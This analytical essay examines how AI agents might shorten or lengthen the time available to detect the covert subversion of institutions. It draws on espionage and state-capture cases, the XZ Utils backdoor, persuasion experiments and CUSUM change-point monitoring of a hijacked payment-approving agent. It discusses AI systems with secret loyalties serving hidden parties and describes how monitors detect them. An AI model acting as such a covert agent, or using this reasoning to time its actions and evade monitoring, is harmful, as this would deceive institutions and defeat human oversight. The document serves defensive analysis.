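# Machine speed and scale, and the time available to detect the subversion of institutions

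## What is the window for detecting subversion, and how long did past penetrations last?

Institutional subversion means covertly making an institution's people, procedures or decisions serve an outside or hidden party. Espionage is its most familiar form. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), gave American secrets to Cuba from the mid-1980s until 2001. In state capture, private interests gain a hold over public bodies. A judicial inquiry found that the Gupta family had done this in South Africa under President Jacob Zuma. Organised crime also infiltrates public bodies. In October 2012 Italy's government dissolved the city council of Reggio Calabria over its ties to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia.

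In a subverted institution, most staff still act in good faith, and most of the work is what it would have been anyway. The party behind the subversion must avoid being noticed by anyone with the power to stop it, and the longer it succeeds, the more access and protection it can gather.

Until recently the hidden party was always a person or group. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions (such as sending messages, running code or filing forms) with little human direction, could now do some of the same work. They could act faster, taking more actions per day within one institution, and at greater scale, working on more institutions or people at the same time. Defenders might then have less time to find and stop the subversion, or the volume of activity might reveal it sooner. Judging which is more likely requires a way to measure the time available and some idea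 of how long human penetrations have lasted.

### The window, the two lags and the margin

The window for detecting subversion is the time from the first hostile act to entrenchment. A subverting party is entrenched once it can block or outlast attempts to remove it, for example by having the investigator dismissed or waiting out the scandal.

Two delays on the defending side use up the window. Detection lag is the time from the first hostile act until someone able to act has good reason to suspect it. Response lag is the time from that suspicion until the activity stops. What remains is the margin:

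margin = window − detection lag − response lag

If the margin is negative, the response comes too late.

In an invented case, a human penetration of an institution entrenches itself after 60 months. The institution detects it after 36 months and takes another 12 to stop it, which leaves 12 months to spare. A machine-speed penetration of the same institution entrenches itself after 6 months. Its activity is conspicuous, so the institution detects it after 1 month, but the inquiry, legal review and removal still take 12 months.

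| Case (months) | Window | Detection lag | Response lag | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human penetration | 60 | 36 | 12 | +12 |
| Machine speed, old response | 6 | 1 | 12 | −7 |
| Machine speed, faster response | 6 | 1 | 2 | +3 |

The institution detected subversion earlier in the second row than in the first, using only 17% of the window before noticing the machine, compared with 60% for the human. It still lost because its response took 12 months and the window was only 6, so it would have lost even if it had noticed the machine on the first day. With a 2-month response, it would have finished with 3 months to spare.

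Suppose AI speeds up both the subversion and its discovery by the same factor, *k*, while the institution responds at its old pace. With the same numbers, the margin becomes (60 − 36)/*k* − 12 months. Doubling the pace (*k* = 2) therefore cuts the margin from 12 months to zero, even though detection has sped up as much as subversion.

This is why the phrase "compressing the window" causes confusion. People use it both for earlier discovery, which helps the defender, and for faster entrenchment, which hurts the defender. In the terms used here, the first is a shorter detection lag and the second is a shorter window. Both can happen at once, as in the invented case, and the outcome then depends on whether the time left after discovery is longer than the response lag.

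These definitions are hard to apply to real cases. Entrenchment can rarely be dated, and observers tend to recognise it only when an attempt at removal fails. Detection lag also depends on who counts as "able to act". A colleague who has only a suspicion does not count, and a security officer who hears about that suspicion may or may not.

### How long known American spies lasted

The best public record of how long human penetrations last is a database of Americans who spied on their own country. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research office, has kept it since the 1980s. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed the 209 people then in it. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related offence. The rest include people who defected, died or struck a plea bargain before they could be convicted,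 where the evidence against them was clear. Herbig sorted all 209 into three cohorts by the year they began spying.

| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

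By Herbig's counts, 56 of 209 people (27%) spied for five years or more, while 44% either never passed anything or stopped within a year. An earlier edition of the study, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), also described most espionage by Americans as short-lived and poorly paid. The popular picture of a mole who spies for decades does have some basis in real cases. John Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for about 20 years, and his arrest in 1985 led the Pentagon to create PERSEREC.

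A minority of cases can do most of the damage, so the longest-lasting penetrations matter more to a defender than the typical one. Herbig and Wiskoff's list of the most "successful" spies, judged by public impressions of the harm they did and by how long they lasted, includes Walker, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI.

The share of spies whose careers lasted five years or more fell from 37% to 26% to 18% across the three cohorts, a decline Herbig calls "heartening" for counterespionage. The first drop reflects a wave of young enlisted men in the 1980s who tried to sell secrets and mostly failed, which enlarged the total used to calculate the percentage. Without the people who passed nothing, the share is 40% for the first cohort (25 of 62), 42% for the second (19 of 45) and 25% for the third (12 of 48). So among spies who did pass information, long careers became no less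 common in the 1980s. They appear less common after 1990, but part of that drop comes from how the study collected its cases.

These figures also measure something narrower than the window. They cover the time from a spy's first act to the last, which combines the detection lag and the response lag. They don't show when a spy became impossible to remove, and most spies never do, because an analyst or a radioman has no power over the people who might investigate. The table does show that institutions have often taken years to notice and stop an insider, compared with roughly a year for typical workplace fraud and days or weeks for a typical computer intrusion.

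### Ana Montes and her recruiter

The Montes case shows what happened during those years. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reconstructed it in detail in its *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), parts of which remain secret.

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice and angry about American policy in Nicaragua. She joined the DIA as an analyst in September 1985, knowing that the agency did not then give applicants a polygraph test. For most of the next 16 years she worked on Central America and then on Cuba, earning top ratings and one of the highest awards open to an American intelligence officer.

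Her method left very little for a security officer to find. She took no documents out of the building. Instead, she memorised what she read, wrote notes afterwards and met her handlers in Washington restaurants every two or three weeks. She assumed the DIA could trace its employees' computer use, so she searched only for topics her job explained. She also took no money. On a typical day at work, she looked like a diligent analyst.

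She repeatedly passed routine checks. During a security review in 1991 she admitted a false statement on her original application, and the reviewer noted some continuing concern about her honesty but renewed her access. Later she passed a polygraph. In April 1996 a coworker reported his suspicions, prompted partly by her behaviour after Cuba shot down two civilian aircraft flown by an exile group that February. A DIA special agent interviewed her in November, checked her account with others and could not substantiate the allegation. The next periodic review, which ended in March 1997, found nothing of concern. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six Americans who went through screening and kept their clearances while they were spying.

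By 1998 American investigators knew that Cuba had an agent in US intelligence, but not who it was. They first thought the agent probably worked at the CIA. They were working through lists of agencies, eliminating one lead after another, and had not reached the Defense Department. One promising clue concerned travel to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but the Air Force command that held the records routinely destroyed them after six months. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed rivalry, personal animosity and poor information sharing between agencies for letting the agent, Montes, continue spying for a number of years.

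The case moved faster once investigators had a name. The Pentagon's leadership knew of the investigation by late November 2000, and FBI agents arrested Montes ten months later, on 21 September 2001. Part of the delay was deliberate. The FBI wanted more time to watch her, hoping she would lead it to others in the Cuban network. Pentagon counterintelligence officials wanted to limit her access to secrets without alerting her, and to set a time limit on the inquiry. The delay ended after the attacks of 11 September, because Montes was about to join a team that would assess bomb damage in Afghanistan and the DIA's director refused to wait any longer.

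She spied for nearly 17 years. How that time divides between the detection lag and the response lag depends on what counts as good reason for suspicion. If it was investigators settling on her in 2000, the detection lag was almost 16 years and the response lag less than one. If it was the coworker's report, the detection lag was about 11 years and the response lag more than five. The second reading is harsh on the agent who looked into the report, since the coworker had an inference and no evidence. But it shows that an institution can have the right name in its files and do nothing effective with it, a weakness that faster detection would not fix.

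Montes pleaded guilty in March 2002 and agreed to cooperate. Officials debriefed her from that spring until mid-2004, and the case against Marta Rita Velazquez, who had studied with her at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1980s, developed during the same years. In the Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*, prosecutors allege that Velazquez befriended Montes at the university, introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer in New York in December 1984, travelled with her to Cuba for training and helped her get the job at the DIA. Velazquez later worked as a lawyer for the US Agency for International Development, with a Top Secret clearance.

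Velazquez resigned in June 2002, after press reports that Montes was cooperating, and has stayed outside the United States since then. A grand jury indicted her in February 2004, but the indictment stayed sealed until April 2013. The order of events suggests that Montes's debriefings exposed her. The inspector general's account, which draws on those debriefings, also mentions an unnamed Johns Hopkins classmate who went with Montes to at least two early meetings with the Cubans. No court has tried the charges against Velazquez. She lives in Sweden, and according to the ABA Journal's *Law grad's espionage indictment revealed; treaty thwarts extradition*, the extradition treaty does not cover espionage, which counts as a political offence. Montes left prison in early 2023, according to Spyscape's *Spy on the Lam*.

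If the allegations are true, Velazquez worked for Cuba from about 1983 and went undetected for some 19 years. Another person's arrest ended her career in government.

### A captured state

The brothers Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, businessmen from India, built up a group of companies in South Africa from 1993 and became close to Jacob Zuma, president from May 2009 to February 2018. A judicial commission under Raymond Zondo, then deputy chief justice, heard evidence from August 2018 and published its report in parts between January and June 2022. It found that Zuma had helped the family gain influence over appointments and contracts at state companies, including the rail and ports operator Transnet and the electricity supplier Eskom. Zuma and the Guptas have denied wrongdoing.

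2010 is a reasonable starting date, though any choice is a judgement. Themba Maseko, then the head of government communications, told the commission that Ajay Gupta pressed him that year to direct state advertising to the family's newspaper, and that Zuma had phoned him beforehand to ask him to help the brothers. Maseko lost his post early in 2011.

Suspicion arose quickly. In 2011 the three most senior officials of the state intelligence service wanted to investigate the family's influence on government. All three soon left the service, and they later testified that their minister had told them to stop.

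These dates put the detection lag at about a year, a small fraction of the time that Montes went unsuspected, and the people who became suspicious ran an intelligence agency. This made little difference because the Guptas were already entrenched, in that they had a friend with authority over the investigators. The window had therefore closed by the time suspicion arose or very soon after. No plausible improvement in detection would have made the margin positive unless detection had come before the family's influence reached the presidency.

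The rest of the response took about seven years and came largely from people and institutions that President Zuma did not control. In March 2016 Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, said publicly that the Gupta family had offered him the post of finance minister. The Public Protector, an independent ombudsman, reported on the affair that November and called for a judicial inquiry, which Zuma fought in court until he lost in December 2017. From mid-2017 journalists published a large cache of leaked emails from the Gupta businesses. That December Zuma's party chose a new leader, and two months later it forced Zuma out of office. The Gupta brothers had left the country by then, and in 2023 a court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of them.

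Entrenchment is therefore not always permanent. The family could block its own government's spies, but not the courts, the press and the governing party all at once. A negative margin means that the response came too late to stop the subverters from protecting themselves. Removing them may still be possible, but it will be much harder.

South Africa is a single case, and there is no database of state capture comparable to the one on American spies. But it does show that espionage and state capture can continue for different reasons. Montes had no power over anyone who might investigate her and lasted because she went undetected, whereas the Guptas were visible early on but had enough power to avoid being stopped.

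### How the cases came to light

Herbig recorded how authorities detected each spy when open sources mentioned it. The three cohorts have 258 such mentions, sometimes several for one person. Surveillance (83) and tips (71) account for about three-fifths of them. Most of the rest are confessions, telephone taps, offers to sell secrets to the wrong buyer, and a mixed group that includes failed polygraph tests, captured Iraqi documents and police searches related to other crimes.

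These counts call for caution because counterintelligence services protect their methods, and Herbig warns that what they let into the public record may be vague or even doctored. Surveillance also often begins after someone has come under suspicion for another reason, so a high count doesn't mean that surveillance is usually what first exposes a spy. In other cases, it clearly was. The FBI is widely reported to watch the entrances of likely buyers' embassies, yet 39% of spies in the 1980s made their first approach through an embassy. Those entrances were among the few places where someone was looking for spies, which may help explain why so many of that decade's cases ended before any spying had begun.

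Defectors have ended whole operations at once. Cuba ran double agents against American intelligence from 1978 until a Cuban intelligence officer defected in 1987 and revealed the programme. On the day of her arrest, FBI agents told Montes that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given them information implicating her.

Sometimes detection begins with a person who has no connection to the institution. In late 2000 Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, began writing to a jihadist website run from London, and a court later convicted him of disclosing a battle group's planned route. Investigators found the plan on a disk in the home of the website's founder, who was arrested in 2004. In December 2006 Abujihaad's former roommate, under arrest for planning an attack on a shopping mall, told investigators that Abujihaad had panicked at the news of the founder's arrest. Herbig writes that the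 authorities "stumbled on" Abujihaad, whom agents arrested in March 2007, more than six years after his first messages.

Colleagues can help or hinder detection. Herbig and Wiskoff report that some spies were caught because coworkers reported worrying behaviour, while others carried on because coworkers were reluctant to report it. In South Africa, officials who refused offers and people who leaked emails did what the state's controls had failed to do.

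Most of these routes to detection depended on another person who knew something, such as a handler, a roommate, a colleague or an accomplice facing prison. An AI agent that works inside an institution on somebody's behalf has no roommate, and may need no handler who could defect, although the people who directed it might still talk. But it could not carry stolen material out in its head, as Montes did. Whatever it reads, writes or sends passes through computers that can keep a record, provided that the subverting party does not control the record. The durations in Herbig's table therefore show how slowly institutions have noticed people, but are worth very little as a forecast of how long an AI agent would go unnoticed.

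### What the known cases leave out

The database includes only spies whose cases became public. Herbig states that there are undoubtedly others whose cases authorities have kept quiet, and still more whom nobody has discovered. A spy who has gone undetected for 25 years is missing from the table because detection has taken so long, so actual careers probably run longer than the recorded ones, though nobody can say by how much.

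The comparison between cohorts has another problem. The data end in 2015, so a person who started in 1960 had 55 years to complete a long career and be exposed, whereas a person who started after 2010 could not appear in the row for five years or more.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that two people begin to spy each January, and that authorities always catch one after exactly one year and the other after exactly ten. The true share of long careers is then always 50%. A study that closes at the end of 2015 will find all 26 of the short careers that began between 1990 and 2015, but only the 17 long ones that began by 2006. Long careers will appear to have fallen from 50% to 40%, even though counterespionage has not improved. If the long careers last 20 years instead of ten, the study will find only seven of them, and the apparent share will fall to 21%.

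The fall to 18% in Herbig's last cohort could therefore be partly or even largely an artefact. Testing this would require each case's start and end dates and a statistical method that allows for careers that were still under way when the study closed. Herbig uses simple percentages and argues that 209 cases are too few for anything more sophisticated.

Changes in the law and its enforcement also distort the data. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold rise in public espionage cases in the 1980s to a new willingness to prosecute and to new statutes, one of which made it easier to handle secret evidence in court. Before that, the government had more reason to deal with failed attempts quietly, so the figure of 9% for early spies whom authorities intercepted may well be too low. That would make the early cohort look more successful than it was. Classic espionage for a foreign government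 also fell from 94% of the first cohort to 78% of the last, which includes eight people who leaked secrets to the public or the press, an offence that can be over in days.

Comparing the two editions of the study gives a rough check on whether long spying careers are discovered later than short ones. In the 2002 edition, about one-fifth of 150 known spies, or some 30 people, had spied for five years or more. In the 2017 edition, 56 of 209 had. The total rose by a net 59 people and the number with long careers by roughly 26, which is more than two-fifths of the increase. Some of that may come from changes in coding or in the range of offences covered, so the figure is weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that short careers are discovered first and long ones afterwards, sometimes decades later. For example, prosecutors date the start of Velazquez's alleged conspiracy to about 1983, but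 Herbig lists her among the earlier spies who came to light only after the 2008 edition had gone to press.

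## Which steps of subverting an institution can AI speed up?

Past subverters spent much of their time waiting. After Cuba recruited Montes, she had to wait for the DIA to hire her, and the Guptas had to wait until the 2009 election for their friend Zuma to become president. A faster subverter could have written more applications or courted more politicians, but it could not have brought the election forward. How much AI shortens the time available to detect subversion therefore depends on how much of that time subverters spend working rather than waiting.

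### Six steps, and who sets their pace

Someone who wants to subvert an institution has to find targets, gain access, earn trust, get authority, change decisions and hide the evidence. Each step involves both work, which they can do as fast as their abilities allow, and delays that the institution imposes on everyone.

| Step | Work the subverting party can speed up | Delays the institution imposes |
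|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Reading staff lists, tenders and profiles | Few, though vacancies open on the institution's dates |
| Gaining access | Applications, forged papers, code, approaches to staff | Hiring rounds, vetting, procurement |
| Earning trust | Useful work, messages, favours | Probation, reviews, the time colleagues take to form an opinion |
| Getting authority | Lobbying, discrediting rivals | Appointments, elections, fixed terms |
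| Changing decisions | Drafts, advice, forged evidence | Meetings, budgets, court terms |
| Hiding the traces | False records, cover stories, deletions | Audit dates, records that somebody else holds |

The order is loose. Montes hid her traces from the start, and a briber can change a decision without holding any post.

AI can speed up the search for targets more than any other step, because almost all of it is reading. But detailed profiles of the targets may be less useful for persuading them than they seem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting experiments on AI persuasion. One team found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Another team ran large-scale experiments and found that personalisation made little difference and that factual detail mattered more.

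Gaining access and trust depends on the institution as well as on whoever seeks them. An AI agent can fill in a thousand job applications while a person fills in one, and North Korean remote workers already hold jobs at several companies under false names. But each employer still decides at its own pace, and new US federal employees usually serve a probationary year.

Institutions have the most control over timing when they grant authority. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, and a full term on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lasts 14 years. This control protects only posts with fixed terms or formal procedures. A leader who can remove officials at will doesn't have to wait for their terms to end. Maseko lost his government post in South Africa the year after the Guptas approached him.

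The pace of decisions varies just as much. A legislature passes a budget once a year, while a benefits office may settle hundreds of cases a day. An AI agent that already drafted the office's recommendations could alter them on the first morning of its attempt. An institution's own schedule can also erase a subverter's traces, as when the routine destruction of travel records removed a clue to Montes without her doing anything.

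### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose that a campaign takes *I* days of waiting for the institution and *A* days of the actor's own work, one after the other. If AI makes the actor's work *k* times faster, the campaign takes:

new duration = *I* + *A*/*k*

Computer engineers know this relationship as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. For a campaign of 1,000 days, it gives these durations:

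| Days of waiting | Days of work | Work 10 times faster | Work 100 times faster | Work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 910 | 901 | 900 |
| 500 | 500 | 550 | 505 | 500 |
| 50 | 950 | 145 | 59.5 | 50 |

Suppose a campaign to subvert an institution takes 1,000 days. If 900 of those days are spent waiting, doing the rest of the work a hundred times faster saves only 99 days, and even an infinitely fast subverter would need 900. If only 50 days are spent waiting, the same speed-up cuts the campaign to about 60 days, making it almost 17 times faster overall.

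If each campaign ends in entrenchment and the institution needs 90 days to respond to a suspicion, it has about 811 days to notice the first campaign, but it can't stop the second even if it notices on the first day.

A subverter who doesn't mind which institution it captures can shorten the wait, which the formula treats as fixed, by looking for an institution that grants authority quickly. Suppose that one institution in 50 would give a stranger real authority within three months. A person who can court only one at a time may search for years. An AI agent that courts 100 at once has an 87% chance of finding at least one such institution (1 − 0.98^100), provided that each decides independently. Searching widely doesn't help a subverter who needs a particular central bank or ministry.

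### XZ Utils, a campaign to earn trust

The public record of the attack on XZ Utils is detailed enough to date most of the steps. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby and decided which changes to accept. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how somebody using the name Jia Tan came to share that power and then hid a backdoor in the program, a secret way into other people's computers.

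Jia Tan sent a first harmless patch, or proposed change, on 29 October 2021 and several more over the following months. In April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" began to complain on the project's mailing list that patches were taking too long, and "Dennis Ens" joined him a month later. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was unpaid. Ens expressed sympathy, but wrote that the community wanted more and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many of the addresses behind these emails appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

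| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From first patch to direct control over the code | 30 December 2022 | 427 |
| To Jia Tan's first release of the program | 18 March 2023 | 78 |
| To the insertion of the backdoor | 23 February 2024 | 342 |
| To discovery | 28 March 2024 | 34 |

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident. While working on a computer's performance, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long and used more processing power than they should. He traced the cause to XZ Utils and privately warned the organisations that distribute Linux. By the time he warned them, the backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two major versions of Linux. The Intercept (2024) credits him with averting a large-scale security catastrophe. Debian withdrew the compromised release on the day of his warning.

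As with Montes, the detection lag depends on where the count starts. It was 34 days from the insertion of the backdoor, but 881 days from Jia Tan's first message. The response was far quicker than in the Montes case because Debian could return to an older version of the program without holding a hearing or knowing who had sabotaged the new one.

AI could have saved some of those days more easily than others. No project rule required Jia Tan to wait almost a year between the first release and the backdoor. Jia Tan probably spent some of that time on groundwork and perhaps some on caution. If AI had made the 420 days after Jia Tan gained direct control a hundred times shorter and left the first 427 unchanged, Jia Tan would have inserted the backdoor after 431 days instead of 847.

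The first 427 days would have been harder to shorten. Collin was slow to deal with patches because he lacked time, and sending him more patches would not have given him more time. He also seems to have come to trust Jia Tan through months of help, much of it off the public list. If a stranger had sent him a year's worth of good patches in one week, he might have been impressed or alarmed.

The complaining emails were an attempt to shorten this wait, and Cox believes they worked. Pressure can shorten a delay that depends on a person's judgement, though it normally can't move an election date. AI agents could pose as any number of impatient strangers at very little cost.

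XZ Utils had no vetting, probation or personnel office, so the case gives little idea of how long a ministry would make a newcomer wait. The project was closer to a small charity or local body that depends on one overworked person and welcomes any help.

### Winning people over

There is now good experimental evidence on part of a separate question, whether AI could do the persuading itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, and they compared each change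 of opinion with that of people who had chatted to an AI system about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The strongest human persuaders had a financial incentive, since the best of them could win £1,000. The debaters also helped to choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

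AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second, more than 500 times as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters several hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but they were still 4.1 points behind. That gap fell to zero when the researchers held the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

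Writing 500 times faster therefore made the AI only about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters, presumably because a person still had to read what it wrote. An AI agent that poses as a human colleague may gain even less, because it would have to write at roughly a human pace to avoid being found out, and at that pace the AI in the experiment only matched the coached debaters. If somebody secretly made an office assistant serve their own ends, it could write at full speed, because its users would already know it was an AI and expect long, instant answers.

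The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading would probably hinder a subverter who needs an official's loyalty for years, but it might not matter to one who needs a committee to approve a contract that same afternoon.

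The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, with at most £1 at stake, whereas Montes's handlers cultivated her for years and asked her to betray her employer and risk prison. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, and they caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Inside an organisation, a newcomer competes with such people, and staff can check a surprising claim with a colleague before they act on it. The results are therefore better evidence about whether AI can change a single decision than about whether it can earn trust.

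### How fast can AI change an institution?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. Coups have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep offices running, and any of them could refuse. A leader would need far fewer of these people if AI systems did the same work. The paper also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, which serve one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses them.

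Such a leader gains most by skipping steps, because a subverter who needs nobody's cooperation has much less trust to earn. If winning over colleagues took 400 of the 900 days of waiting in the earlier example, skipping it would cut the campaign from 901 days to 501, which saves more time than any increase in typing speed could. It would also leave fewer people in a position to object. Mcebisi Jonas, for example, could tell the public about the Guptas because they had needed a finance minister and had approached him.

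The argument holds only where AI systems already do the work of the people whose cooperation would otherwise be needed. If officials still sign a ministry's payments, they can refuse. So the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe grows as institutions hand such work to AI, and there is serious dispute about how quickly they will.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI to affect society slowly even if the technology itself improves rapidly. They see many steps between a new capability and its effects, with limits outside the AI system that better technical design cannot overcome. Organisations have to change how they work, and laws may have to change too. Their example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite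 the cost.

Only some of these limits slow a subverter. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides from the same project, divides the path into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A hostile group is an early adopter, so it can use an AI agent to find targets, forge records and write applications as soon as the agent works, without waiting for anyone else to adapt. But once it is inside an institution, it has to wait for the same appointments and budget rounds as everyone else there. The argument therefore applies most to getting authority and to decisions that follow a calendar, and least to finding targets and hiding traces.

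In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about the labour market on the speed of adoption and their argument about misuse on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They don't claim that slow adoption will protect society from misuse. They are right to separate the two arguments, because slow procedures also hamper defenders. An institution that needs a year to appoint a director may need as long to remove one, in which case the delay that gave defenders more time to detect the subversion also slows their response.

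Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. The persuasion experiments are some evidence against this, since AI clearly beat trained humans at changing opinions and raising money. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is a weak test of whether people will act against their interest. The prediction was also about humans with simple automated tools, while those in the experiments could not even paste in prepared text.

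The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. If the paper is right, institutions will hand more of their work to AI within a few years, which could shorten more of their delays as well as the subverter's own work. In the 1,000-day example, suppose that an institution automates its hiring checks, approvals and purchasing, and this cuts its 900 days of waiting to 90. A subverter who works a hundred times faster would then need 91 days, compared with 901 if the institution had not automated. Elections and fixed terms would stay as they are, but many other delays exist only because people take time to read and decide.

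*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a process of this kind that can happen without a subverter. People lose influence over their institutions in small steps as AI systems take over more of the work, and each step may look sensible to the people who approve it. The paper cites a similar scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which competition drives institutions to automate their internal work to operate faster. The institutions also come to prefer dealing with other automated companies, which close deals faster.

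Most of the steps on the list are absent from this account. No hidden party picks targets, persuades people to give it access or conceals what it has done. The institution still transfers authority and its decisions still change, but it arranges both itself, in the open. This is not institutional subversion, and because there is no first hostile act, neither the window nor the detection lag has a starting date.

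*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause in development, or a public scandal that made institutions take work back from AI systems, would break the sequence. But the effect on deliberate subversion doesn't depend on the whole scenario coming true. An institution that has automated its approvals to save money has already reduced the time available to detect a later attempt to subvert it. It could track this by recording which decisions still need a person's consent and how long that person spends on each.

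## Does faster activity raise an alarm sooner?

An AI agent that does a hundred days' work in one day also leaves a hundred days' worth of records. If somebody checks those records, the speed that shortens the window should also shorten the detection lag. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem since the 1950s, at first mostly for factories. They asked how soon an inspector watching a stream of measurements can tell that a machine has gone wrong. From their answer, we can estimate how much earlier the alarm comes when a subverter speeds up, and how many hostile acts it commits before anyone stops it.

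### Adding up small pieces of evidence

Statisticians call this task change-point detection. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, and Keith Devlin described it for general readers as "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". Their book lists identifying financial transactions that might be criminal as one use of change-point detection, according to *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024).

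A single odd act rarely proves anything. Suppose AI agents approve payments in an office, and 10% of honest approvals go to suppliers the office has not paid before. Someone secretly takes control of one agent, and 14.5% of its approvals then go to new suppliers. No single payment exposes the agent, since honest agents pay new suppliers every day. But each payment provides some evidence, because the hostile agent's approvals are 1.45 times as likely as an honest agent's to go to a new supplier, and only 0.95 times as likely to go to a familiar one.

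A monitoring program can combine these ratios into a running score by adding their natural logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A payment to a new supplier adds 0.37 to the score, and a payment to a familiar one subtracts 0.05. On average, the score falls by 0.009 per payment for an honest agent and rises by 0.01 for the hostile one. The program raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

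The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule of this kind in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + evidence from the latest act)

If the score could fall below zero, years of honest work would leave an agent with a deeply negative score, which would take a long time to climb back after someone subverted the agent.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules like Page's are asymptotically optimal, meaning that any advantage another rule could have becomes negligible as false alarms become rarer. Lorden judged each rule by its longest average delay, whenever the change came and whatever had happened before it, which is a sensible standard against an opponent who may choose when to start. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), later proofs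 showed that CUSUM is the best rule by this standard at any false-alarm rate.

### How many acts until the alarm?

A low threshold catches a hostile agent sooner, but it also means that more honest agents will reach it by chance. The threshold therefore depends on how many false alarms the institution will put up with. If *G* is the average number of acts between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence in each hostile act, then approximately:

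acts until alarm = ln(*G*) / *D*

Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each act supplies *D* of evidence on average and the alarm requires ln(*G*), so the number of acts needed is ln(*G*)/*D*. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same expression as a lower limit on the average delay of any method when false alarms are very rare.

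In the payment office, *D* is 0.01. Let *G* be 1,000,000. Even with a value this strict, an institution with 10,000 agents that each approve 10 payments a day would have a false alarm every ten days, although a single agent would have one only about every 274 years. The natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is 13.8, and dividing that by 0.01 gives an alarm after about 1,380 hostile acts.

Those 1,380 acts take 138 days at 10 acts a day and 1.4 days at 1,000 acts a day. The detection lag is inversely proportional to speed, which supports the view that a faster subverter is detected sooner.

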